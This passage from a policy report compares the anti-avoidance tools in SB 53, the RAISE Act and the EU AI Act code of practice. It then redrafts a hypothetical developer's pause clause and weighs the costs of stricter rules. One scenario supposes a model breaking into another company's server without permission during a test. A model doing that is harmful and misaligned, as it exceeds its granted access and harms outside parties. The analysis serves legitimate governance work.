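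Thresholds can also move automatically. The merger threshold rises with the size of the economy, and reached $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). There is no equally accepted index of AI training efficiency, so adjusting an AI threshold would require judgment. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds as often as every three or six months. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a dangerous model would drop out of the group when better ones appeared, even though it would be no less dangerous. Frequent changes also make it harder for a developer to know at the start of a long project which duties will apply at the end.

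### Notice, assessors and whistleblowers

A company is less able to escape a promise at the last minute if it must announce any change well before the change takes effect. Under SB 53, a company has 30 days after a change to publish it. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must send an updated framework to the AI Office within five business days. Both rules allow a change to take effect before the company has to disclose it.

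Outside assessors address another weakness, which is that companies judge their own models. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), the policy director at METR, warned that companies might publish detailed test results that nobody outside had examined. Painter wanted technically skilled outsiders to check that the tests were hard enough to show what a model could not do. The EU code generally requires independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

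Employees can reveal what an assessor would miss. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the ways to detect training runs that a developer has not declared. Employees may also know why a run stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and an anti-avoidance rule needs that evidence of motive. However, SB 53's protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who manages the computing cluster may know more about an undeclared run, but would have to rely on general labour law.

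| Tool | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Affiliates' revenue; later training of the same model | The same, plus groups acting in concert | Cumulative compute |
| General anti-avoidance rule | No | No | No, but the Commission can designate models |
| Graduated duties | Two levels of developer | Two levels of developer | Two levels of model; the code sets shorter deadlines for some incidents |
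| Measures joined by "or" | No | No | Yes, compute or designation |
| Rebuttable presumption | No | No | Yes |
| Power to update the threshold | Officials recommend, the Legislature decides | The statute fixes the number | The Commission can change it |
| Notice before a framework changes | No | No | No |
| Outside assessors | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | The code requires them, with exceptions |
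| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | Through general labour law | EU whistleblower law; the code bars retaliation |

The EU has more of these tools than either state. None of the three makes a company wait before it weakens its own framework.

### Redrafting a pause clause

Suppose a developer called Hazel has published this promise:

> If Hazel determines that a model can meaningfully assist a severe cyberattack, it will pause development of that model until it has specified appropriate safeguards. Hazel may revise this policy.

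Almost every phrase in Hazel's clause leaves room to avoid the commitment. Painter described the original idea behind such policies more strictly, as halting work that advances capabilities until the safeguards are "prepared and implemented". The table applies that idea and some of the tools above to the clause.

| Part | New wording | Gap it closes | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Hazel, its affiliates and any partner that trains the model with them | Hazel could move the work to another company | Partners may refuse to work with Hazel |
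| Trigger | The model completes three of ten attack exercises chosen by an assessor, or enters an outside system without permission | "Meaningfully assist" has no clear limit | A trivial incident could count |
| Burden of proof | The pause continues unless the assessor rules out the danger within 14 days | Hazel could wait for proof that never comes | Imprecise tests could hold back harmless models |
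| Judge | A regulator picks the assessor, and Hazel pays in advance | Executives judge their own product | The assessor may make mistakes or leak secrets |
| Duty | Within 48 hours, stop release and all training that could make the model more capable; safety tests may continue | "Development" could mean almost anything | Hazel and the assessor may disagree about which training serves only safety |
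| Restart | The assessor confirms that the safeguards work; the pause lapses after 90 days unless the assessor renews it with written reasons | Hazel could restart with safeguards that exist only on paper | A slow assessor could let a justified pause lapse |
| Changes | Weaker wording takes effect 90 days after publication, and never during a pause | Hazel could rewrite the promise once it became expensive | Hazel may be stuck with a mistake, or give notice early just in case |
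| Avoidance | The assessor disregards arrangements made mainly to keep a model outside the clause | Hazel could find a route that nobody foresaw | Ordinary business decisions come under suspicion |

Suppose a Hazel model enters another company's server during a test on March 1. Under the old clause, Hazel could keep training while it spent months deciding what the incident meant. The new clause requires training to stop by March 3 and the assessor to report by March 15. If the model only followed a link that somebody had left open, Hazel loses about two weeks to a false trigger. If the assessor cannot rule out the danger, the pause continues.

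The new clause still has no exception for cases where a rival is already running a dangerous model. Painter explained that under METR's early proposals, a developer that thought stopping would make things worse could continue, but it had to tell the authorities that the risk was now intolerably high, press for government intervention and be open with its staff and the public. Adding such a term would make Hazel more willing to sign, but it would also bring back the danger that two rivals each use the other as an excuse to continue.

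Hazel would probably object most to the outside judge, which is also the most important change. If Hazel picked the judge itself, it could choose a lenient one, and that would weaken every other row in the table. The last row is the easiest to give up, because the others already cover the known loopholes and it depends most on guessing at motives.

### The case against tightening

Vague duties discourage lawful work as well as avoidance. HSF Kramer compares merger filing with tax, where people may arrange their affairs to pay less, and sees no obligation to structure a deal so that it must be reported. A developer under Hazel's last term might keep training a larger model than it needs only because a smaller one would look suspicious, which would waste money and could increase the danger.

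Measurement and security are also expensive, especially for small companies. Painter noted that some companies had reached the AI frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research. Detailed compute accounting and outside tests would add to the burden. A large company could spread these costs over far more revenue, so strict rules could also protect it from competition.

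The most serious objection is that companies may abandon strict promises, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, or never make them. That could be a loss even if the promises never led to a pause, because in Painter's experience such policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff in advance.

In an invented example, ten laboratories each expect to build one dangerous model. A loose clause would stop half of these models at the laboratories that sign it, and a strict clause would stop 90 percent. The loose clause would stop five models if all ten laboratories signed it, while the strict clause would stop 3.6 if only four did. At least six laboratories would have to sign the strict clause for it to stop more than five models.

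A statute removes the need for signatures, but its opponents can bargain with legislators over the wording, as they did over SB 53's revenue test.
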